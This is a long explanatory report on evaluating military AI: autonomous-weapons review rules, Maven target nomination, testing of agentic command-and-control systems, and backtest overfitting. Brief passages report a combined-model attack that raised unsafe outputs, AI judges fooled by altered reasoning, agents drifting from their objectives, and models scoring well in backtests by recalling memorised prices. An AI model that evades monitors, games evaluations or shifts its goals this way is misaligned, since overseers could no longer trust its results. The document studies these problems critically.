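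### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon now requires senior officials to look at such evidence before it fields some weapons. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines and unguided munitions.

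The directive requires tests in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. An adaptive enemy matters because the 3/*n* rule assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same source. If a drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher from one angle in a thousand, random trials would put its error rate at 0.1%. But an enemy who discovers the angle can park buses that way and cause the error every time, so testers have to search for such weaknesses deliberately.

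The weapon must also keep its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. After a software change, testers must rerun earlier tests to check that the safety features still work, and must examine any new behaviour the weapon is capable of. On paper, this retesting deals with the problem that software updates pose for Waymo's mileage record.

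Most fully autonomous weapons then need approval from senior officials at two points.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human control | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Operators have training, written procedures and a display they can readily understand |
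| Testing | There is a plan for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

The directive requires testing to a standard that matches the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and leaves officials to decide what this means for each weapon. It does not set a maximum failure rate. A single limit for every weapon would make little sense, since an interceptor over open sea endangers fewer bystanders than a drone in a city. But without any limit, officials can approve a weapon without stating how many unintended attacks they are prepared to accept.

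Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, and target objects rather than people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming.

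The exemption for defending bases makes sense because a crew may be too slow to approve each shot when dozens of missiles arrive at once. But it would probably cover a Patriot battery guarding an airfield, the kind of weapon that shot down the Tornado. In an emergency, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review requirements for other weapons, except the legal review.

Whether a weapon needs a senior review can depend on how the Pentagon interprets a phrase. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected or choosing their own targets. The article also describes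 weapons that may be capable of full autonomy but are used with a human approving each attack. Tests done with human approval are poor evidence that the weapon can later be used without it.

The 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help programmes through the process. Breaking Defense reported that experts saw no major new limits in the revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and there is no public count of approvals and refusals. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strict the reviews are in practice or check whether they have ever stopped a bad weapon.

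### Licensing a weapon like a human operator

A review just before fielding suits a weapon that stays the same afterwards. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), David Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, proposed licensing weapons and vehicles that keep learning. The licences would be based on accumulated evidence, as they are for the military's human operators. A trainee pilot flies with an instructor, then alone, and later in bad weather or combat. A drone could likewise earn permission for one task at a time, much as California's staged permits let a car company move from supervised tests to driverless ones.

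The analogy with pilot licences is appealing because they work tolerably well even though nobody tests a pilot in every possible situation. They also tie permission to the pilot's record, which can grow, and an authority can suspend a licence if that record gets worse.

But a pilot's examiner also relies on many assumptions that the test doesn't check. Someone who lands well in a crosswind can almost certainly also recognise a hospital and doesn't want to bomb it. In the terms used for the museum's robots, people are similar enough that the examiner can rule out most of the dangerous candidates in advance. An examiner can't assume this about a machine, as the LIBERO policies that ignored their instructions showed.

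Unlike human pilots, identical machines can pool their test results. If 100 identical interceptors each complete 30 exercises without an error, together they have 3,000 clean trials. This puts the upper limit on their error rate at 0.1%, if the trials are independent and represent real use. If each interceptor has been learning separately, however, they are no longer identical, so each has only its own 30 trials and the limit rises to almost 10%. If they all learn the same thing through a central update, the earlier trials apply only to the old version, and every interceptor may acquire the same new fault on the same day.

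Software also can't be held answerable for mistakes the way a human operator can, so a commander has to remain responsible for a licensed machine. Peacetime experience, however long, won't include the tricks an enemy is saving for a war. Licensing is therefore most useful for weapons that don't learn between updates. Each version could earn wider permission from its own record, and a major update would narrow that permission again.

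### Faster approval in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Pentagon has been reducing the checks on new systems before they reach users. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support, saying a review had found redundant and non-essential work there. The administration's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, so a smaller independent office leaves more of the judgement to interested parties.

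In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that set a target of fielding new AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board with power to waive requirements that aren't in statute, and listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to speed. The target applies to general AI models rather than finished weapons, but contractors can build such a model into a weapon. A test team running one independent trial every hour would complete 720 in 30 days, and even if none failed, the error rate could be as high as 0.4%. A trial with live aircraft and a thinking opponent takes far more than an hour.

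The board can't waive the operational testing that US law requires before full production of major weapons programmes. It seems able to waive the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09, because these are Pentagon policy rather than law, but how far its authority extends over weapons is unclear.

The Pentagon's guidance on counter-drone weapons shows in more detail how it wants to save time. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memorandum requiring officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction". According to a Pentagon release reposted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials are to reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions and grant interim or conditional approvals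 when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. They must not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

Much of this is sensible. Reviewing the same system twice for the same use wastes time, and a conditional approval can restrict a weapon to places where errors do little harm. The weak point is the word "comparable". A jammer that works safely at a desert base may interfere with aircraft near a city airport, and an official with a deadline has a reason to overlook the difference. The policy also requires a written rationale for every denial, so refusing a request takes more work. These weapons guard bases where friendly aircraft may be flying, as Patriot did in Kuwait.

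### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could help, since a policy can fall behind the technology as easily as a test can.

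The memorandum also orders officials to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, with limited waivers (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). Anthropic had refused to remove contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. One can fairly argue that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how a country arms itself. But a supplier may know the most about how its model fails, and the threat of losing a contract discourages it from objecting to a particular use.

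A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by closing their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore gain a great deal by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into such an accident. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent this and whether the 90-day deadline had left time for proper analysis. The deadline applies to writing the policy, not to testing weapons, and officials could write a strict policy in that time. However, the memorandum's stated aim of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment strengthens Gallego's concern.

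The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, and there was still no public sign of one in early December. The new version's testing requirements are therefore unknown, and the 2023 text presumably remains in force. The Pentagon might also approve a revision without announcing it. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without an announcement, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

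The Post recently reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several requirements from a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons, including that the weapons work predictably and reliably. Governments often resist international commitments that they accept at home, so this is only weak evidence about how the directive might change.

Congress could take part of the decision away from the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law and specify criteria for testing. Liang reports that weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or stop an attack, and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The bill would make the operational test office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, responsible for ensuring that weapons work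 as expected against adaptive enemies. The House committee's version would have the Pentagon consider many of the same issues but leave it more discretion. Liang wrote that it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

If a statute required the review, the waiver board could not waive it and the next 90-day rewrite could not change it. But the statute would also be harder to correct if its definitions worked badly, as they might with the scattered tanks.

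### Lives lost to delay and lives lost to error

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds, set out in his AI strategy, that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than using imperfect AI. Announcing a new command for drones and robots in September 2026, he said that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same article puts drones' share of Russian casualties in Ukraine at about 70%. That figure shows how much drones matter, but it doesn't measure what autonomy adds, because people fly many of them. A better argument for speed is that test results go out of date. If the enemy changes its jamming every month, a weapon may pass a year of careful trials against jamming that is no longer used. Patriot also supports the case for speed, since its nine engagements protected people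 whom a longer test programme might have left exposed.

The argument against compressed testing is that it leaves soldiers and civilians to discover the faults that testers miss. Combat is a realistic test, but it can hide faults. If a drone destroys the wrong truck behind enemy lines, its operators may record a success. Even when a fault is discovered in combat, it may not be possible to fix it there. The second Patriot shootdown came ten days after the first, despite the standby order issued in between. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the officials setting up the new command wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. Competitions and exercises can reveal faults before they kill anyone, provided that somebody independent looks for faults as well as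 hits.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose testing takes *m* months, and going without the weapon costs *d* lives a month. Let *q* be the chance that the weapon has a serious fault, *r* the chance that testing would find it, and *L* the number of lives the fault would cost in the field. If testers can fix any fault they find, testing saves lives on balance when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *d* × *m*.

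With a 20% chance of a fault, a 50% chance of finding it and 50 lives at stake, testing saves five lives on average. If testing takes three months and each month of delay leads to one death, the Pentagon should test. If each month leads to four deaths, it should field the weapon now, preferably in places where a fault would do less damage. Gallego's warning about lost bases implies that *L* is larger than the immediate deaths, while Hegseth argues that *d* is larger than officials have assumed.

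Both could be right, and for most weapons nobody has published an estimate of any of these quantities. The counter-drone policy will at least produce records of delays and denials, which may help to estimate *d*. Estimating *q* and *L* requires records of what goes wrong after approval. The Senate committee's bill would create a repository of such records, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

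## AI that proposes targets to human commanders

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding targets and planning strikes. It proposes targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. The senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 apply to weapons, so software that only advises a commander may fall outside them. But a strike on a wrongly proposed target is as irreversible as one by an autonomous drone. Human approval is not always much protection against such mistakes, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had the final say.

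### From a video feed to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir now builds the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a target passes through these steps:

1. **Detection.** Computer-vision models search drone and satellite images and put a yellow box around each possible target.
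2. **Combination.** The software puts the detections on a map with other intelligence. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.
3. **Review.** Analysts confirm or correct the labels.
4. **Ranking.** An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack the target. Users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. **Strike.** A user can order the attack from the same screen and then watch the result.

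Large language models let analysts query the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Analysts used Anthropic's Claude this way when the Iran war began in February 2026, although President Trump had just ordered agencies to stop using it.

An accuracy test of the vision model covers only the first step in proposing a target. If the model correctly labels a building as a warehouse, but a database still lists it as an arms depot three years after the army moved out, the proposal is wrong even though the model made no mistake. Analysts can't tell which detections to check first if the screen puts the same yellow box around doubtful and near-certain ones. An analyst with only thirty seconds to review a proposal may also miss an outdated record that they would notice if they had ten minutes.

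In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argue that evaluators should test the model, data, interface, operators, command structure and tempo together. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University.

### Measured accuracy

Very few accuracy figures for Maven are public, and those are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. According to Bloomberg figures from early 2024, relayed by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow.

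Computer vision has improved since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how the current system performs. There seems to be no newer public breakdown by weather, and none at all by terrain, such as desert, forest or city. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" for it in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

Figures for speed and staffing are easier to find. CSIS cites an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but gives no error rates to support this.

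Even an up-to-date version of the 60% figure would measure only how often Maven recognises a tank, not how often it mistakes something else for one.

### Why most alerts can be false

Consider an invented detector that looks for rocket launchers among trucks. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it flags 95% of the launchers. Its specificity is also 95%, so it correctly ignores 95% of the ordinary trucks and flags the other 5% by mistake. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, the share of alerts that are right is

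0.95*p* / [0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)].

The table shows what happens when the detector examines 10,000 vehicles.

| Share that are launchers | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 0.5% | about 48 | about 498 | 9% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. A developer who tests it on a balanced set of images, half of them launchers, can truthfully report that 95% of its alerts are right. In a region where only one vehicle in fifty is a launcher, nearly three-quarters of its alerts will be false. To reach 95% there, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of ordinary trucks, a fiftieth of its current rate. To show a rate that low by the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 ordinary trucks without a false alert.

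The share of scanned objects that are real targets can also fall during a war. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, reportedly told the White House in July that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. That list isn't the same as everything a detector scans. But if strikes destroy most of the launchers in an area and the detector keeps scanning it, a growing share of its alerts will be false.

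A second source of information helps a lot if its errors are independent. Suppose a radar with the same error rates checks the 680 alerts in the middle row. It confirms about 180 of the 190 launchers and 25 of the 490 trucks, so 88% of the confirmed alerts are launchers. Frank Whitworth, who led NGA at the time, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers". But a second source adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A decoy may fool both the camera and the radar, and two reports may rely on the same outdated database.

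### A thousand nominations a day

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 nominations, or proposed targets, every day. The number of false nominations that get through depends on how many of the 1,000 are false and on the catch rate, the share of false nominations that the reviewers reject.

| Catch rate | False targets approved if 95% of nominations are right | If 28% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5 a day | 7 a day |
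| 90% | 5 a day | 72 a day |
| 50% | 25 a day | 360 a day |

Reviewers who catch 90% of false targets would still approve 72 a day with the weaker nominations. They may also reject real targets, which the table doesn't count.

The share of false nominations that reviewers catch depends partly on how much time they have for each one. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day have a total of 9,600 minutes, or just under ten minutes for each of 1,000 nominations. CSIS cites an unnamed NGA official who said that language models had made targeting five times faster. If the same reviewers received 5,000 nominations a day, they would have less than two minutes for each. Suppose 5% of nominations are false and the shorter time cuts the catch rate from 90% to 50%. The number of false targets approved would then rise from 5 a day to 125, even though the model is no less accurate.

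Nobody seems to have published how Maven reviewers' catch rate changes with the time they have. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, note that many military systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check that this works. One reason is that testers can run software through a huge number of cases, whereas a study of operators may have only a few dozen participants.

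Helmer and colleagues also warn that a system that is 95% reliable can perform worse in practice than one that is 90% reliable if people struggle to fix its errors, as with the museum's two planning programs.

A 98% approval rate could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking its nominations. One way to find out is to mix known false nominations into an exercise, much as airport security services add fake weapons to X-ray images, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 90 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%, at least under the conditions of the exercise. Reviewers also need information that didn't come from the system they are checking, which the Patriot crew largely lacked.

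### What is known about the Iran war

Describing Maven's use in Iran, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He wrote that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", but elsewhere in the statement he said that coordinating targeting took hours instead of weeks, which may refer to a different stage. He added that the question was no longer whether the approach works. The number of targets struck does show that the system can operate on a large scale, but the statement gave no figures for false nominations, rejected nominations or civilian harm that would help show whether it chose the right targets.

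Use of Maven has also spread quickly. Stanley counted over 50,000 users in May, and a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Many of the newer users presumably have little experience with it.

*US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report in which unnamed sources said that Maven, with Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) cites a CSIS estimate that, after three weeks, US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed.

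O'Connor reports that a strike on the first day of the war hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. His article calls the strike "AI-linked" and mentions media reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hadn't released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, and no public official finding attributes the strike to AI. *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a second-hand account in Money.bg based on unnamed sources, says the preliminary findings pointed to outdated coordinates from an intelligence agency. Even if that is right, it wouldn't show whether software played any part, because a planner working from a paper list could also use an outdated coordinate.

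Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to check them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures could repeat the same mistake faster. He recommends assessing the effects of each operation, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the software is making things better or worse.

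The public evidence doesn't include that comparison. Shoker and Dorsey cite a count by the monitoring group Airwars of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the war's first 40 days. The count doesn't show whether a strike planned with AI was more or less likely to kill civilians than one planned without it. People also make targeting errors on their own. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

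### What the revised doctrine changes

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, states that humans currently initiate actions. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that US forces may need completely autonomous systems. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The document isn't public, so outsiders can't check how these passages fit together.

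Moving people from initiating actions to monitoring them could matter a great deal when reviewers are short of time. Suppose they get through only 800 of the day's 1,000 nominations. If every strike needs a person's approval, the other 200 targets have to wait, but if the software goes ahead unless somebody objects, all 200 are struck without review. With 5% of nominations false, about ten of those strikes would be on false targets. It isn't clear whether the doctrine would ever allow this for strikes, as opposed to less dangerous actions such as redirecting a surveillance drone.

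### Whether states should prove fitness first

Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove that AI systems that propose targets are fit for use before deploying them, because the public can't inspect the systems itself. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions and avoid disproportionate harm. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a tool can undermine all three duties if it leaves people too little time to make these judgements, even if a person approves every strike. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had 20 seconds to validate a target. AI companies mostly test their models in calm, static settings, and don't test for compliance with humanitarian law or how officers behave under pressure.

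Shoker and Dorsey apply the same standard to software meant to protect civilians. The Pentagon says its civilian protection centre developed a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to validate such data by 97% in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey say that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that saving time doesn't show the information became more accurate. The centre's staff fell from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

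A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Human approval matters for accountability, because somebody has to answer for each strike, but it doesn't show how many false nominations that person catches. A human could approve every target, as the Pentagon says, and the approvals could still often be hasty, as Shoker and Dorsey argue.

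No test can prove that a system will never propose a school as a target, and while the military waits for proof, it keeps using older methods that also kill civilians. A fairer standard might be to show that the new process makes serious errors no more often than the old one on the same cases, at the tempo commanders intend to use. The standard's strictness should also depend on what the software does. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic checks of proposed targets against public maps. If such a check wrongly flags a target, the usual result is a delay, so the Pentagon could reasonably adopt it on weaker evidence than it would need for a program that generates new targets.

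### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system that may be harder to test. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, it uses AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The department promises "rigorous testing" and repeats that the software doesn't select or strike targets on its own. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

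In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine what rigorous testing could establish. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents on testing military AI, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They identified eight assumptions in four clusters and argue that agents weaken all of them.

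| Cluster | What testers assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | An agent makes up its own sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | They can list the inputs in advance | An agent chooses what to look up as it works |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and databases is fixed | New tools, allied systems and agents can join after approval |
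| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from the same process | Each step depends on the last, so small early differences can grow |
| Stability | Test results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memories can change behaviour while the version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | An agent may change its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other messages that nobody specified in advance |
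| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Agents change, delegate work and act faster than a person can follow |

In one of their examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit to another support area. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who samples proposals by type would count both as reassignments and might test only the first, although the second could be disastrous.

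The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system doesn't change. Waymo knows when it releases new software, but an agent that remembers last week's missions may already behave differently from the one that passed the test, even without an update. A change in the agent's priorities is also hard to judge from outside, because an agent responding sensibly to new intelligence can look the same as one that has misunderstood its commander.

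On composability, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two language models that each complied with less than 3% of an attacker's harmful requests. By combining them, the attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time. Combining agents can also produce honest errors. One agent may write a sound supply plan and another a sound strike plan, but the plans may assume that the same trucks are in different places. Reynolds's audit compares two studies at the point where they meet, but here that point is a message that doesn't exist until the agents are running.

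### Narrower claims that tests could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable for command and control". They set out ten narrower claims that evidence might support if the methods mature.

Testers could approve the agent for a single role under stated conditions, such as suggesting where to send surveillance drones in one region. They could check every step it took and count an unsafe step as a failure even if the final answer looks fine. They could also put some rules into separate software that blocks an action before it happens. Such a rule might block the nomination of any target within 500 metres of a listed hospital until a second officer signs, though it would not protect a hospital missing from the list.

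Another three concern change over time. Testers would have to tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, find its cause, and correct it quickly enough for the mission. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it some of the same inputs as the fielded system, and compare the results.

The last four deal with groups of agents. Testers would need to test the group as a whole, inspect the messages between its members, trace failures to their source and detect behaviour that appears only when the agents work together.

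Most of the methods are immature. For example, Richard and colleagues recommend using one AI model to judge the steps another takes for exploration rather than certification. Such judges are useful because people can't read thousands of records, but in one study the paper cites, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues also want expiry conditions on approvals and a named owner for whatever the tests leave unknown.

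Richard and colleagues used only public documents and a dozen interviews, mostly with people they knew, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They ran no experiments, and inferred the weaknesses by comparing how agents work with what the test methods require. The study therefore shows a gap in the published case for trusting agents, not that Agent Network is unsafe. They also left the eighth assumption, supervisability, for later research because assessing it requires studies of human operators, although the Pentagon's assurance that a human makes every decision depends on it.

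### The case for continuous benchmarking

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* is more optimistic about standard tests. It proposes that the Pentagon benchmark AI models before awarding a contract and keep benchmarking them while they are in service. Tests would be specific to a mission and region, and teams inside the military would attack the models to find weaknesses. A shared repository would track the results over time.

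The memo also calls for tests of people and AI working together. It cites a Pentagon research programme on autonomous air combat, in which expert test pilots could override the software and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Human control can therefore improve or worsen a system's performance, and only a test that includes the humans will show which.

Regular benchmarking would address some of the problems that Richard and colleagues identify. Regional tests could show whether a detector still struggles in snow, and repeated tests could reveal changes in an agent's performance. But a fixed set of tasks can't cover an agent that chooses its own inputs, and contractors may learn to raise their systems' scores without improving how they perform in the field. According to the memo, there is no consensus on how often to repeat the tests.

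Someone also has to act on a bad benchmark result. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions on when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance drifts. A benchmark might show that a detector's false alerts have doubled without anyone being required to withdraw it.

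For target nomination, the most useful addition to the memo's plan would be a test of reviewers under time pressure. The Pentagon could give reviewers a known mixture of real and false nominations at rates of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 a day, and measure the share of false nominations they catch at each rate. A commander could then limit the number of nominations per reviewer based on how many false targets still get through.

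## Trading algorithms, backtests and pre-trade limits

A commander who limits the number of nominations per reviewer can reduce mistakes without knowing which nominations are false. Financial regulators take a similar approach to trading algorithms, which are programs that decide what to buy or sell and send the orders themselves. Once another trader has accepted an order, the firm usually can't take it back, so a faulty program can keep losing money until someone disconnects it. The main American and European rules limit the damage that bad trades can do, without requiring a firm to prove that its program makes good ones.

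Trading firms measure performance mostly with backtests, which simulate a trading strategy on past market data. Suppose a firm wants to buy any share that has fallen three days in a row and sell it a week later. It goes through last year's prices day by day, notes the trades this rule would have made, and adds up the gains and losses after fees. A backtest costs almost nothing to run and puts no money at risk.

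The usual score is the Sharpe ratio:

SR = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns.

The risk-free return is what the money would have earned in safe government debt. A strategy that returns 12% a year when safe debt pays 4%, with a standard deviation of 8%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. With twice the standard deviation, the ratio would be 0.5, roughly the long-run figure for the American stock market.

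### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year is close to a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that one such strategy shows a ratio of 2.5 or better is only about 0.6%. If a firm tests 100 of them and keeps the best, a ratio that high is much more likely, because the firm has selected the highest of 100 draws.

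Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, use an approximation for how high that draw will be on average:

E[max] ≈ σ × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))].

N is the number of independent strategies and σ is the standard deviation of their measured ratios. γ is a constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from a standard bell curve stays below with probability p. For 100 strategies and one year of data, σ is 1, so

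E[max] ≈ 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 ≈ 2.53.

If a firm backtests 100 independent strategies with no skill on one year of data, it can expect the best one to show an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. Using more years of data lowers this figure, because the standard deviation of the estimated Sharpe ratios is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years. Testing more strategies raises it.

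| Skill-free strategies tested | Expected best ratio, one year of data | Four years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The bottom row is realistic, since Bailey and López de Prado point out that analysts can now backtest millions or even billions of strategies.

Their correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, compares the winner with the expected best of the skill-free strategies instead of with zero:

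DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)].

Z turns the result into a probability. SR is the measured ratio per day, SR₀ is the expected maximum per day, and T is the number of daily returns. The term g₃ describes how lopsided the returns are, and g₄ describes how often they are extreme. According to an article from the investment association CAIA, the threshold also depends on how many strategies the firm tried and how much their ratios varied.

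Suppose returns follow a bell curve and a strategy shows a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 over a year. If the firm chose that single strategy in advance, the formula gives 99.4%, which is strong evidence of skill. If it was the best of 100 strategies, the formula gives 50%, and it would need a ratio of about 4.2 to reach 95%. Harvey (2013) offers a related remedy, a "haircut" that reduces any reported Sharpe ratio to allow for the number of tests behind it.

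Both corrections need an accurate count of the trials. A firm that reports only 10 of its 100 tests raises its result from 50% to 83%. Analysts can also undercount by accident, by forgetting an idea they quickly dropped, or overcount, by treating 100 slight variations of one rule as independent trials. In terms of evidence fibres, a skilful strategy and a lucky one can have identical backtests, and the number of discarded strategies is the missing measurement.

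### Language models that remember the prices

A language model can do well in a backtest without any strategy if its training data includes what happened next. *StockBench* (2025) reports that GPT-5, with its search function off, correctly described how Apple's shares moved in 2021. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 share index to within 1% for dates covered by its training data, but made much larger errors for later dates.

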